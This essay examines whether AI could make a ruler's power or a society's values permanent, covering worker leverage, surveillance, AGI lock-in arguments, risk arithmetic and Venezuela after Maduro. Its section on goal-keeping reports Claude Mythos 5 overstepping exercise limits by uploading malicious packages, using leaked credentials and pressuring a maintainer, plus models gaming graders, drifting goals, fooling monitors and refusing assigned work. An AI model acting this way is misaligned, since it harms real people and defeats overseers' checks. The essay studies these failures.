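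Von Knebel is more sceptical of the idea that elites shared power because they feared revolt, partly because countries with heavily armed citizens have not been more likely to become democracies. But gun ownership is a poor measure of that fear, since a general strike can frighten a government without guns. Von Knebel also cites the British prime minister Earl Grey, who reportedly described electoral reform as a way to make revolution unnecessary. If fear of revolt did matter, AI threatens democracy through this route too.

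A calculation with invented figures shows why a ruler's dependence on workers matters so much. Suppose a country produces goods worth 100 a year, a general strike would destroy 60, and there is a 20 percent chance of a strike if the ruler refuses to make concessions. The expected loss is 12, so the ruler should be willing to give up as much as 12 to prevent the strike. If surveillance reduces the chance of a strike to 15 percent, the most the ruler should offer falls to 9. If machines do most of the work and a strike would destroy only 6, it falls to 1.2, even without surveillance.

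Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, argues that owners of capital and workers have needed each other throughout history. If AI and robots end that dependence, elites will have reason to undo reforms such as public education and no reason to support a basic income for people who lose their jobs. Carvalho considers this outcome unlikely but catastrophic. Theories of gradual disempowerment start from a similar loss of influence but don't require anyone to seize power.

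Citizens without leverage wouldn't necessarily be poor. If AI multiplied a country's output by ten, a payment that once took 5 percent of output would take only half a percent, and a ruler might willingly pay that to keep the population content. Some oil monarchies treat their citizens generously on roughly this basis. But citizens would lose the ability to insist on such treatment. They would live well only as long as the ruler wished, and because comfortable people have less reason to revolt, the ruler would be safer.

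This argument bears more on holding power than on taking it. Someone staging a coup is concerned with the next few days, before a strike can do much damage. A ruler who wants to stay in power for decades has to deal with workers who could stop production in any year, and in the past this gave rulers a lasting reason to make concessions. The essay *Democracy isn’t ready for the AI revolution* suggests tracking how many people must cooperate before a government can use force, and how much the state depends on ordinary people's work and taxes. By both measures, even the most advanced countries in 2026 still depend heavily on their citizens. The argument is about a possible future, and the studies of facial recognition do little to confirm or refute it.

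### False alarms, single systems and angry professionals

Sceptics reply that AI could also make a ruler less secure. Jason Anastasopoulos, who studies public administration at the University of Georgia, gives one reason in an interview with Gultasli (*Assoc. Prof. Anastasopoulos*). Any system that predicts who is dangerous will make mistakes, and when real threats are rare, most of the people it flags will be harmless.

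Suppose a country of ten million people contains 100 serious plotters, and its AI flags 99 percent of them but also wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else. It flags 99 plotters and about 100,000 innocent people. If the police punish all of them and one in 500 of the innocent turns against the regime, the system creates about 200 new opponents, twice the number of plotters it was meant to find. Anastasopoulos expects rulers to respond by making the system less sensitive, which lets real plotters escape, and then to make it more sensitive again after a scare. He calls this cycle "threshold whiplash".

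His example from China involves deliberate misuse rather than a prediction error, so it shows that visible abuse can provoke people, not that inaccurate AI does. When customers of failing banks in Henan province tried to protest, the authorities stopped them by falsely labelling them as infected with COVID-19, and the public outcry forced the government to back down. More accurate AI would also reduce the number of false alarms, and a careful ruler could watch the people it flags without punishing them. The objection is strongest for crude systems used by heavy-handed police.

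Relying on AI also gives a ruler a new point of failure. Officers in a police force of 50,000 make separate mistakes, and some notice what others miss. If one system does most of the watching, a flaw in it affects every city, and anyone who discovers the flaw can exploit it in all of them. Local officials can also corrupt the system through the data it learns from. Anastasopoulos notes that regional leaders in China play down signs of trouble in that data because they want to report stability to Beijing. A government that has hired fewer police because it trusts the system, as Chinese prefectures did, has fewer officers to fall back on when it fails.

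People who lose their jobs to AI may also resist a new ruler. Earlier machines mostly replaced manual workers, but AI increasingly threatens skilled professionals, and Anastasopoulos thinks this could bring them into populist movements that have drawn mainly on the working class. Lawyers, engineers and civil servants know how institutions work and how to organise, so they would be difficult opponents.

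How much danger displaced workers pose to a new ruler depends on the order in which AI replaces people. If it replaces office workers years before it can replace soldiers and police, the ruler will face millions of angry and capable citizens while still relying on human officers, some of whom will have unemployed relatives in the crowd. If AI can replace soldiers and police first, the ruler can wait for the anger to pass. Carvalho expects AI to automate mental work before physical work, which would leave an AI-backed ruler more exposed to revolt than dictators are today, perhaps for several years.

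## How could temporary control be made permanent?

A ruler who has survived coups and uprisings will still die eventually, and may still be threatened by other states. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) give the most detailed argument that AI could solve both problems. They claim that AGI would make it technically possible to build institutions that pursue almost any goal for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. They say much less about whether anyone would do it.

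Under their definition, a feature of society becomes locked in at a particular time if its long-run fate was notably uncertain until then and far fewer outcomes have a real chance afterwards. The probabilities are those of an imaginary observer who has watched millions of civilisations like ours but still can't predict the weather. A regime's confidence in its own future therefore doesn't make it locked in, and lock-in can happen without anyone noticing.

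Entrenchment is only one form of lock-in. Human extinction also counts under this definition, as does a wave of space settlement that scatters people too widely for anyone to govern them all again, but neither keeps a ruler in power.

The philosopher Toby Ord had defined lock-in differently, as the point at which key features of the future become almost impossible to change. Finnveden and colleagues avoid this definition because it depends on whose abilities count. A dictator might be able to repeal the regime's founding law but never want to. The philosopher William MacAskill, in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), considers such cases central and therefore prefers their 2023 definition, though he notes that no sharp line separates lock-in from other lasting effects. But as Finnveden and colleagues admit, their definition treats a dictator's rash decision and the settled view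 of a society that has reflected for centuries as the same kind of event.

### Store the goal, act on it, survive

To last, an institution must preserve its goal exactly, have AI systems that faithfully pursue it, and withstand whatever might destroy it. Finnveden and colleagues argue that AGI makes all three possible. They assume AGI costs no more than human workers, but it needn't be much smarter than people.

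People have mostly preserved goals in writing, which leaves out too much. Nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about a dilemma that modern technology has created. An AGI could spend years learning what an institution's founders meant and then judge new cases long after their deaths. An emulation of a founder's brain could also judge new cases, if that technology is developed.

Digital storage also makes it possible to correct errors. Suppose each copy of a bit has a 1 percent chance of flipping before the next check, independently of the others. With three copies and a majority vote, the chance of reading the wrong value is

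3(0.01)² − 2(0.01)³ ≈ 0.0003

or about 1 in 3,400. With five copies it is about 1 in 100,000. The institution can repair the damaged copies after each check and start again. Computation can work the same way, with separate machines repeating each step and passing on the most common answer. A computation of *w* steps then takes a number of steps proportional to *w* log *w*, which is affordable even when *w* is enormous. Copies in many places protect against earthquakes and fires.

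Getting AI systems to act on the goal is harder, because nobody yet knows how to make advanced AI reliably do what its developers intend. Finnveden and colleagues think a dominant power would face an easier version of this problem, because it would need only human-level systems. It could also ban competing AI, so its own could be slow and expensive, and it could spend heavily on understanding how its systems work. It might also accept a system whose values were close to its own if the alternative was to hand power down through many generations of human heirs.

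Even a well-made system's goals might drift. Error correction prevents a system from misremembering its goal, but not from changing that goal after correctly processing new information. If an AGI's values were spread across many habits and intuitions, as people's seem to be, learning about the world could alter them. An institution could respond by frequently resetting its systems to a tested state, or by having less experienced copies supervise more experienced ones. It could also have many copies, each briefed differently, vote on important decisions. If some argument kept changing the copies' values, the institution could forbid its systems to consider that argument or, in the extreme, halt philosophy altogether.

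In the last part of their argument, Finnveden and colleagues assume a "dominant institution" that already has uncontested military and economic power. It could survive an asteroid or a supervolcano by keeping energy supplies that don't depend on sunlight. It could also assign an AI to watch every person, though they think it would need far less surveillance than that. In 2022, renting chips with roughly the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour. At that rate, watching one person around the clock would cost about $88,000 a year, more than most people earn. But computing has become between 6 and 300 times cheaper each decade, and a thirtyfold fall would bring the annual cost below $3,000.

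Finnveden and colleagues think the arguments about storage and disruption are solid. They are less sure that the AI systems would stay loyal, because they know of no way to rule out every source of drift. They are most confident about stability for millions of years on Earth, since an institution could achieve that by stopping progress completely.

### What ended earlier regimes

No government has lasted anywhere near that long, which seems to be evidence against all this. Finnveden and colleagues reply by listing what brought earlier governments down or changed their aims, and asking whether each cause would still apply.

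| Source of instability | Example | What AGI could change |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign powers | Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lost a world war after twelve years | Little directly, unless one power comes to dominate the world |
| Ageing and death | New leaders changed the course of the Soviet Union and communist China | Longer human lives, or software that doesn't age |
| Technology that favours new values | The printing press helped Protestantism to spread | A dominant group could adopt or suppress each invention, until no major ones remained |
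| Rebellion with help from the regime's supporters | Military coups | Loyal machines could replace the supporters |
| Rebellion against the supporters' will | Revolutions that defeat a loyal army | Overwhelming force and surveillance |

Foreign countries can also destabilise a regime without invading. Japan had almost entirely given up guns, but it rearmed after an American fleet arrived in 1853. Finnveden and colleagues cite the economist Bryan Caplan, who argues that Soviet party members lost faith partly because they saw that people elsewhere were richer and happier. Loyal machines would not prevent this kind of influence while people still ran the state.

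Holden Karnofsky, in *Weak point in "most important century"*, gives a similar list and adds the difficulty of monitoring a whole society. He also notes that most modern governments try to improve their citizens' lives and so don't want things to stay as they are. Karnofsky had argued in a series of essays that advanced AI could make this the most important century in history, and this essay covers lock-in, one of the series' weakest points. He calls his earlier treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy", says that no in-depth technical report supports it, and is still far from confident after explaining it further. He also thinks most of his wider argument would survive without it. *AGI and Lock-in* later supplied much of the missing detail, but it too is reasoning about technology that doesn't exist.

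### Heirs, copies and a Politburo of Stalins

The invented president with two rival children and an ambitious head of security needed a successor whom nobody could dispute. Medicine that stopped aging might remove the need for a successor, but on its own it would help most rulers very little. Finnveden and colleagues mention an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg in which the average dictator would hold power for only four more years if people didn't age. That fits history, since colleagues usually remove rulers long before they would die of old age. Caplan considers succession by far the largest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and China. Both can be right, because leaders' deaths may be rarer than coups and still change policy more than anything else. Immortality would therefore help rulers most once they have consolidated power.

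MacAskill imagines Stalin in the 1950s uploading his mind or training an AGI to imitate him closely, then living indefinitely and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. This would be a poor way to build a stable regime. Finnveden and colleagues observe that people's goals are partly about themselves, so copies of one person can come into conflict when each pursues its own happiness. Many of the copies of Stalin would presumably want to be in charge. Human minds also change with age, mood and company, and emulations might too.

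A purpose-built AI with no ambitions would avoid this difficulty. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, think it would be much easier to secure permanent loyalty from AI supporters than from human ones. In the later essay, MacAskill expects most future beings to be AI systems whose preferences somebody chose. A dictator might then not need to watch the population, because its members would sincerely approve of the regime. This works only if the designers can be certain of the result, so it depends on the same technical achievement as a loyal army.

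### A constitution that AI enforces

An AGI-based institution would let a ruler, or a government of any other kind, solve the succession problem without making anybody immortal. MacAskill describes how a dominant power could enforce a constitution indefinitely:

1. It trains an AGI to understand the constitution and to have enforcing it as its goal.
2. It gives this AGI the means of enforcement. The AGI might run the country directly, or every military and police machine might obey the constitution and refer disputes to the AGI.
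3. It stores copies of the AGI's neural weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, in many places.
4. As the working systems learn and change, it reloads the original and has it check that they still hold their original goals.

MacAskill compares the last step to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the American constitution, instead of asking the Supreme Court.

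Reloading the original AI system to inspect its successors can stop small errors from building up. Suppose each generation of AI systems creates the next, and each handover has a 1 percent chance of introducing a serious flaw. After 100 handovers, the chance that the original goal is intact is only 37 percent. If the original system inspects every new generation and catches 99 percent of the flaws, the chance rises to 99 percent. But this figure assumes that each inspection is an independent test. If the original system can't recognise a certain kind of flaw, repeated inspections won't catch it.

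A reloaded original also has no information about the intervening centuries. Somebody has to brief it before it can judge, for example, whether a new kind of digital citizen may vote, and a slanted briefing could bias its judgment. Finnveden and colleagues suggest waking several copies, giving them the evidence in different orders, and letting them discuss how to brief further copies. They concede that this would reduce the arbitrariness but might not remove it. Some situations, such as one that unfolds over many years, may also be impossible to reproduce in a test. A disloyal system that could recognise such a situation might behave well until it occurred. To guard against this, they propose supervising systems closely whenever something unprecedented happens and inspecting their internal workings for signs of bad intentions.

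A single country could set up such an institution within its borders. Two countries could also use one to enforce a treaty, if each could verify what the other's machines would obey. MacAskill notes that a single country's institution would last indefinitely only if that country dominated the world or could permanently keep its share of power.

### Lock-in escape velocity

None of this technology has to exist when a ruler takes power. Finnveden and colleagues point out that an institution could become more stable gradually, first securing itself for a few decades and using that time to learn how to last longer. MacAskill calls one version of this lock-in escape velocity. The leaders of a world government secure their rule for 10 years, use that time to secure another 20, use those to secure another 40, and so on. The point of no return could therefore come well before anyone knows how to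 make a regime permanent.

Whether such a process ends in permanent rule depends on how fast the risk falls. Let *r*ₖ be the chance of losing power during period *k* for a ruler who has survived until then. The chance of surviving *n* periods is

*S*(*n*) = (1 − *r*₁)(1 − *r*₂) … (1 − *r*ₙ)

A ruler who faces a constant 5 percent risk of losing power each year has a 0.6 percent chance of lasting a century. If the risk is instead 10 percent per period, and each period is twice as long as the last, starting at 10 years, the ruler has a 35 percent chance of lasting ten periods, or 10,230 years. The table compares this with cases where the risk per period also falls. All the figures are invented.

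| Risk of losing power | Chance of lasting 10,000 years | 1.3 million years | 1.3 billion years | Forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% every year | Practically 0 | Practically 0 | Practically 0 | 0 |
| 10% in every period | 35% | 17% | 6% | 0 |
| 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% … | 74% | 70% | 67% | 0 |
| 10%, 5%, 2.5%, 1.25% … | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% |

Provided no single period makes defeat certain, a ruler has some chance of lasting forever only if the risks across all periods add up to a finite sum, *R*. That chance is at least 1 − *R* and at most e^(−*R*). When the risk halves each period, *R* is 10 + 5 + 2.5 + … = 20 percent, so the chance is between 80 and 82 percent. In the third row the risk also falls towards zero, but 1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼ + … grows without limit, so every such regime eventually ends.

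A regime can therefore be certain to end eventually even if its yearly hazard approaches zero. In the second row, the hazard falls from about 1 percent in the first decade to about 0.002 percent in the tenth period, and the regime still has no chance of lasting forever. For most purposes, though, that would be little comfort, because the regime could still outlast everything that anyone now cares about. With a 6 percent chance of surviving 1.3 billion years, it would have the same chance of lasting until roughly the time when the ageing sun makes the Earth uninhabitable for complex life.

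Half of the total risk in the last row comes in the first ten years. If the risk shrank by only a tenth each period, the regime's chance of lasting forever would drop from 81 to about 36 percent. Even a tiny risk adds up if it never falls. Finnveden and colleagues cite Ord's estimate that natural disasters have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing an existential catastrophe this century. If every century carried that risk, a regime facing no other threat would have a 37 percent chance of lasting a million years.

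MacAskill assumes in his example that the leaders double their security each time, and gives reasons why they would try. Staying in power helps them promote whatever they value, and if medicine extended their lives, they would live to enjoy the benefits. Finnveden and colleagues add that AGI might force them to try. If AI made political and technological change ten times faster, a decade would contain a century's worth of events. A ruler who had a 5 percent risk of losing power in each year's worth of events would then have a 0.6 percent chance of lasting the decade. Even a ruler who wanted only to die peacefully in office would need far more stability than past rulers had.

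Karnofsky gives a further reason to expect lock-in eventually, as do Finnveden and colleagues. A society that stays open to change can lock itself in at any later time, but it can't choose to reopen afterwards. If the chance of lock-in were 0.1 percent a year, it would be about 63 percent over a thousand years. The argument holds only if the yearly chance stays above some minimum. An open society could try to reduce that chance, perhaps by permanently forbidding certain kinds of institution, though such a ban would itself be a small lock-in.

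When MacAskill restated the idea in a forum post, *Bootstrapping to viatopia* (2025), the commenter Jacob Watts objected that it seems to hold the leaders' motives constant. Over successive periods they might lose interest, quarrel or come to believe in something else. Leaders can change their aims without losing power, so the objection is stronger against the claim that their values would stay fixed than against the claim that their rule would continue. But a quarrel between leaders could end the regime in any period, and in the first few periods AI may not yet be able to prevent this.

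### Rivals, inventions and shared flaws

The sum of the risks includes threats that no ruler can foresee, and it would be infinite if even one of them never weakened. New technology is an obvious candidate. MacAskill expects the danger to fade as society approaches technological maturity, the point at which people have discovered every major technology. Finnveden and colleagues think a dominant group would be safe much sooner, because a weaker faction would need an invention powerful enough to overcome the group's huge lead in machines and money. Both claims are reasonable for familiar kinds of weapon, but neither comes with an estimate of the risk from unfamiliar kinds. The table shows how much the sum depends on whether that risk keeps halving or declines more slowly.

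A regime could best protect the goal by stopping research, which would prevent surprises and keep its AI systems from drifting, since they would encounter nothing new. But a ruler who controls only one country, and so still has serious rivals, could not safely do this, because any rival that continued its research would eventually have better weapons. Stagnation would also leave the regime stuck on Earth unless it had already learned to settle other planets.

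Karnofsky thinks competition between societies is the source of change that technology seems least likely to remove, but it might still end. The first country to automate research could gain the equivalent of several centuries' lead, the great powers could agree to divide up space, or space settlements could be much easier to defend than to attack. MacAskill says that past periods when defenders had the advantage, such as the ages of castles and of trench warfare, were all temporary, but thinks advanced technology could make the advantage last. A reader of MacAskill's summary, Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, asked what would happen if several immortal institutions with conflicting values fought, and suggested that natural selection would determine the outcome. Karnofsky describes a similar future, in which the most ambitious and aggressive digital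 beings populate most of the galaxy. That could count as lock-in, because the outcome would be predictable, but it would be a disaster for most of the rulers who took part.

The economist Robin Hanson is more sceptical. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), he argues that immortality produces neither stable values nor world domination. Firms, cities and nations can outlive their members indefinitely, yet their values often change greatly. Software doesn't age, but it changes and "consistently rots". Hanson also doubts that one AI project will suddenly outgrow the rest of the world, and adds that even a power that dominated the Earth would meet alien competitors in about a billion years.

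Finnveden and colleagues accept the point about aliens. Hanson's comparison with firms is weaker, since people leave firms and a firm can't restore its founders from a backup. The comparison with software is better. Programs mostly decay because the systems around them change, so even a perfectly preserved program can stop working. An original constitution-enforcing AGI might fail in the same way after a thousand years of new technology and new kinds of citizen. It would still have its goal, but it might no longer understand the world around it. The institution would then have to update the AGI, which risks drift, or stop the world from changing, which brings back the problem of rivals.

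Copies that share the same software can all fail at once. The calculation about bits assumed that errors were independent, and Finnveden and colleagues say that this assumption fails for larger disruptions. Suppose a regime runs on ten data centres, each with a 1 percent chance of being destroyed in a given year. If the causes are separate, the chance of losing all ten in one year is 1 in 10²⁰. Now add a 0.1 percent yearly chance that somebody finds a flaw in their shared software and uses it to disable all ten. The total risk is then about 0.1 percent a year, almost all of it from the shared flaw, and the regime's chance of lasting a thousand years is about 37 percent. Finnveden and colleagues name cybersecurity as their main uncertainty about threats to a dominant institution, because a single hack might do worldwide damage to a centralised system that it couldn't do to a decentralised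 one. A ruler could use several different designs, but would then need some way to settle disagreements between them and to keep each one loyal.

### Do AI systems keep their assigned goals?

The least certain part of the argument is whether AI systems would keep acting on the goal. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) provides relevant evidence from four cases in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security exercises. The models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software comes. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used a leaked password or key from one of them to enter a security company's database.

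Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond the assigned exercise or tried to hide their actions. In one sense, they kept to their goal too firmly, pursuing the task for 10 to 34 hours and disregarding evidence that real people would suffer. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated. When researchers edited the record to make this less plausible, the model acknowledged a greater chance of real harm but continued until the evidence was unambiguous.

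This failure is troubling in an AI meant to enforce a constitution, since constitutions consist largely of limits. A system might keep the aim of protecting the state intact for a century, yet find reasons to dismiss any election that threatened that aim as a sham. A dictator who wanted only obedience would worry less about broken limits, but would still have to fear a system that misread evidence to finish a task.

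The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) saw similar conduct in its own tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that in the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept the code. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the situation in simulation. The model often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models.

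Finnveden and colleagues propose checking separately whether a system knows what the institution's interpreters would want and whether it is motivated to do it. The second check is necessary because, as the British results show, a model can give the right answer about a rule and then break it.

Such checks may be unreliable. Anthropic's audits before release gave no warning of misconduct this severe. One of its newer monitors, an AI system that reads models' reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness, would have missed the Mythos 5 attack because the monitor also accepted the model's argument that everything was simulated. A reloaded original that had to judge its successor's reasoning could make the same mistake.

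A system might also learn to satisfy its inspectors. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) at Apollo Research and OpenAI studied this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. During training, an automated grader scores a model's answers. Whenever the grader rewards what the developers intended, a model that tries to do what they intended behaves identically to one that tries to get a high score, so ordinary tests can't distinguish them. The researchers therefore trained two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy's documents said that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other copy's said the reverse. Both copies then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a piece of work.

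| Version of OpenAI's o3 | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded finishing | Broke it when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

More training made the model's honesty depend more on what it believed the grader wanted. These versions had no safety training, so the figures don't describe the product OpenAI released. But Højmark and colleagues warn that standard safety training might not remove the tendency, because a competent reward-seeker can score as well as a model with the intended aims. The danger for a would-be permanent ruler is that an AGI with this flaw would pass every inspection, then misbehave once the inspectors could no longer control it. Error correction would preserve the flaw perfectly, and the original that checks all later systems would have it too.

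An AI system can also inherit goal drift from the system it replaces. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) describes a stock-trading simulation in which AI agents had to maximise a fictional hedge fund's profits. Recent agents kept to that goal under pressure, but they often drifted when they took over a record of work from weaker agents that had drifted. Resetting a system would clear such a record, but a successor needs to know something of what came before to do its job. Drift is also hard to catch as it happens because, as *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) explains, it builds up gradually through actions that each look reasonable.

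Other results are more favourable to the ruler. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research when working as coding assistants in an AI company. They found no confirmed case of sabotage, though two of the models often refused to take part in assigned work. Anthropic's newer models also do better in a simulated version of the security exercise, where Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took a severely harmful action roughly 30 percent of the time, compared with about 80 percent for Mythos 5. Today's developers are also racing to release competitive products, whereas Finnveden and colleagues imagine an institution that could spend decades on one reliable design.

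The evidence from 2026 therefore doesn't refute their claim about what is possible in the long run, but it suggests that a ruler who handed enforcement to AI soon would be taking a large risk, during the decades when escape velocity requires the risk to fall quickly. For a regime to have a 90 percent chance of lasting a million years, its average risk of failure must be about 1 in 10 million a year. Demonstrating that with 95 percent confidence would take about 30 million years of operation without a failure. No dynasty could accumulate that much experience, but a million copies of an AI could do so in thirty years. However, all the copies would have operated during the same thirty years, and an event unlike any in that period could defeat them all at once.

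If the AI systems abandoned their assigned goal, the ruler's subjects might not regain their freedom. Finnveden and colleagues think a failure to align AGI would be more likely to leave misaligned AI in control than to return the world to ordinary human politics.

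## Is keeping a ruler in place the same as fixing a society's values?

"Permanent control" could refer to the persistence of three different things: a person in power, a regime (the group that holds power and the rules by which it selects rulers), or the values that powerful people act on. Any one or two of these can persist without the rest, which gives six combinations, and there are historical examples of all six. For instance, a regime can outlive its ruler and abandon everything the ruler stood for, or a ruler can stay for decades while the country's institutions and doctrines change completely.

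| Ruler | Regime | Values | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays | Stays | Change | Jerry Rawlings seized power in Ghana in 1981 as a left-wing revolutionary, then introduced market reforms from 1983 |
| Stays | Ends | Stay | Alberto Fujimori, Peru's elected president, closed congress in 1992 and continued the same free-market programme |
| Stays | Ends | Change | Islam Karimov ran Soviet Uzbekistan for the Communist Party, then ruled it as an independent, nationalist state until 2016 |
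| Goes | Stays | Stay | North Korea's leadership passed from father to son in 1994 and 2011, with the same ruling party and much the same doctrine |
| Goes | Stays | Change | After Mao died in 1976, the Chinese Communist Party kept power but gave up collective farming and embraced markets |
| Goes | Ends | Stay | Roman emperors made Christianity the state religion in 380, and it survived the fall of the western empire in 476 |

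The entries for values depend on which values are meant. China's Communist Party gave up collective farms but never the principle that it must rule, so an economist might see a revolution after 1976, while a censored journalist would see continuity.

### Venezuela after Maduro

Venezuela lost its ruler in January 2026 but kept much of its regime. US forces captured President Nicolás Maduro on 3 January and took him to New York to face criminal charges. Two days later his vice president, Delcy Rodríguez, became acting president. Americas Quarterly's *The Way Forward For Venezuela* concluded within weeks that "regime decapitation does not equal regime change", because the same enforcers patrolled Caracas and people were still afraid to dissent.

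Most of the ruling group stayed on. Early in the year, *From Regime Change to Regime Management*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, described Rodríguez as heavily dependent on Vladimir Padrino and Diosdado Cabello, who controlled the armed forces and police. Padrino lost the defence ministry in March and became minister of agriculture the next month, so Rodríguez may have begun to consolidate power over her own allies.

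The rules for choosing a ruler have become less clear. Rodríguez's interim mandate was due to expire after 180 days, on 3 July, and MercoPress' *Six months after Maduro's capture, Rodríguez's interim mandate expires after the quake* (2026) reported that it was unclear what would follow. She was still acting president in late October, when she gave a speech promising elections but no date. MercoPress' *I am the right person* (2026) reports that she also argued in the speech that only someone who knows the state from the inside could lead the transition. Washington's approval now counts too. According to WOLA's *Two Months Without Maduro in Venezuela*, Donald Trump recognised Rodríguez as president in March and called her "president-elect", although she had not been elected to the post.

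By 6 December, Venezuela still had no election date. Jacquelin (2026) reports from Caracas in *Las dos incógnitas que desvelan a Venezuela* that the opposition leader María Corina Machado, who returned to the country on 25 October, remains banned. The government has freed almost two thirds of its political prisoners but still holds more than 350. Most Venezuelans still believe that free elections will come and that Machado will win the presidency. The regime may yet fall, but removing its ruler did not bring it down within eleven months.

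Meanwhile, the regime has moved away from some of its old values. Hugo Chávez's movement stood for state ownership and defiance of the United States. Rodríguez has restored relations with Washington and ordered a review of state assets that the government could privatise or return to their former owners, as reported in Xinhua's *Venezuela's acting president says "revamped" electoral body to organize future elections* (2026). It's hard to tell whether she has changed her mind or is yielding to American pressure. If she is only yielding, the old policies could return once the pressure ends.

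### What it would mean to fix the world's values

*AGI and Lock-in* defines global value lock-in by comparing the times before and after an event. Before the event, powerful actors might still end up with many different values. Afterwards, all of them hold values from a much smaller range, and it is very unlikely that any of them will ever adopt others. Finnveden and colleagues also count a lock-in that ends before civilisation does, provided it lasts at least millions of years and substantially affects how good the long-run future is.

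This definition doesn't mention a ruler. Suppose ten sets of values are equally likely to prevail in the long run, and a dictator who holds one of them gains permanent control of the world. If the dictator has a 40 percent chance of eventually switching to one of the other nine, each of those still has about a 4 percent chance of prevailing. The dictator's original values have become much more likely to prevail, but none of the alternatives has been ruled out. If the chance of switching is only 1 percent, each alternative has about a 0.1 percent chance, and the world's values are close to locked in. A thousand independent governments could produce the same result if they all held the same values and none would ever change them.

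In the Forethought essay on path-dependence, MacAskill considers whether values persist much more important than whether a particular individual or regime does. Those values can include a method for revising them, so a society committed to moral debate could keep that commitment while changing its mind about nearly everything else.

One reason to hold this view is that values guide what powerful people do, whoever they are. MacAskill gives the example of either the United States or China becoming dominant after superintelligent AI is invented. Even if the winner's system of government later changed dramatically, which country had won could still affect how well the future went. Values can also last much longer than the people who first held them. The American founders' liberal ideas, for example, still survive in a recognisable form. MacAskill thinks these ideas could last far longer if the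 United States won the race to superintelligence and the new world order included AGI-based institutions built on them.

This ranking makes most sense to someone comparing futures that last millions of years. People who will live under a ruler for the next forty years have good reason to care who that ruler is, even if nobody's values will last.

### A dictator who changes course

MacAskill accepts that even a world dictatorship might leave the future open, because the dictator could later give up power or think hard about what is right. Some dictators have changed course. Ghana's Rawlings turned to markets, then allowed opposition parties and won two elections. He left office in 2001 when he reached the term limit, and an opponent succeeded him. But Ghana relied on foreign lenders, and its government faced pressure at home and abroad to hold elections. A ruler with an automated army and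 economy would face much less pressure from citizens or foreign governments and lenders.

MacAskill thinks a world dictator would probably reflect less than other people do. Moral progress often depends on open debate, where people have to defend their views against opposing arguments. A dictator wouldn't have to do this and could avoid hearing those arguments at all. Subordinates who exaggerate the army's strength are also unlikely to tell the ruler that his or her idea of justice is mistaken. An AI adviser could say so without fear, but the ruler would decide whether to ask.

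The kind of person who becomes a dictator may make matters worse. MacAskill thinks people who seek and win that much power are more likely than average to be sadistic, narcissistic, manipulative or psychopathic, and so more likely to produce terrible outcomes, such as torturing enemies for entertainment. His claim seems plausible for someone who fights for power, but less so for a company founder or an heir who gets it partly by luck.

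A dictatorship also prevents bargains between people with different moral views. Suppose one group cares most about preserving wilderness on Earth, and another about filling distant galaxies with happy people. If both had power, they could agree to divide the universe so that each got nearly everything it wanted. A dictator who cared about neither goal would have no reason to give either group anything.

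However, Finnveden and colleagues raise the possibility that every institution willing to pursue philosophy far enough would end up behaving in much the same way, perhaps because there are moral truths to discover. A dictator who kept reflecting might then reach the same conclusions as a democracy, so the starting values would matter much less and the main danger would be a ruler who refused to reflect.

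### A population designed to approve

MacAskill expects the subjects of a dictatorship after AGI to approve of it by design, unlike the people in fiction such as *The Handmaid's Tale*, who often secretly hate the regime and obey out of fear. Most of the subjects would probably be AI systems, but parents or governments might eventually be able to choose the preferences of human children too. A ruler who was certain that the subjects would approve would not need surveillance.

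Certainty would be hard to reach, though. In a population of ten billion designed beings, a flaw affecting one in a million would produce 10,000 potential rebels, so a cautious ruler would keep watching everyone. The people alive when the ruler took power would not have been designed, so the ruler would also need to watch them until they died or lost all influence.

The ruler would also have to decide whether the designed population should be loyal to a particular leader or to a doctrine. People who loved the leader would follow that leader through any change of doctrine, but might have no shared purpose after the leader died. If they believed in the doctrine instead, they could preserve it without any leader, but might turn on a leader who abandoned it. Designing a population to approve of its ruler therefore protects the ruler's position, but it protects the ruler's present values only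 while the ruler still holds them.

### Fixed values without a ruler

Designing new beings could also fix a society's values without a dictator. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science usually advances because older scientists die and a new generation takes up better ideas. MacAskill raises the possibility that moral progress works the same way, and depends on newcomers whose elders did not shape their moral views too closely. If all the main AI companies trained their systems to share the moral views of their time, and those systems later made most important decisions and trained their own successors, society might lose its main source of new moral ideas. This could happen even if each company only wanted to avoid offending its customers.

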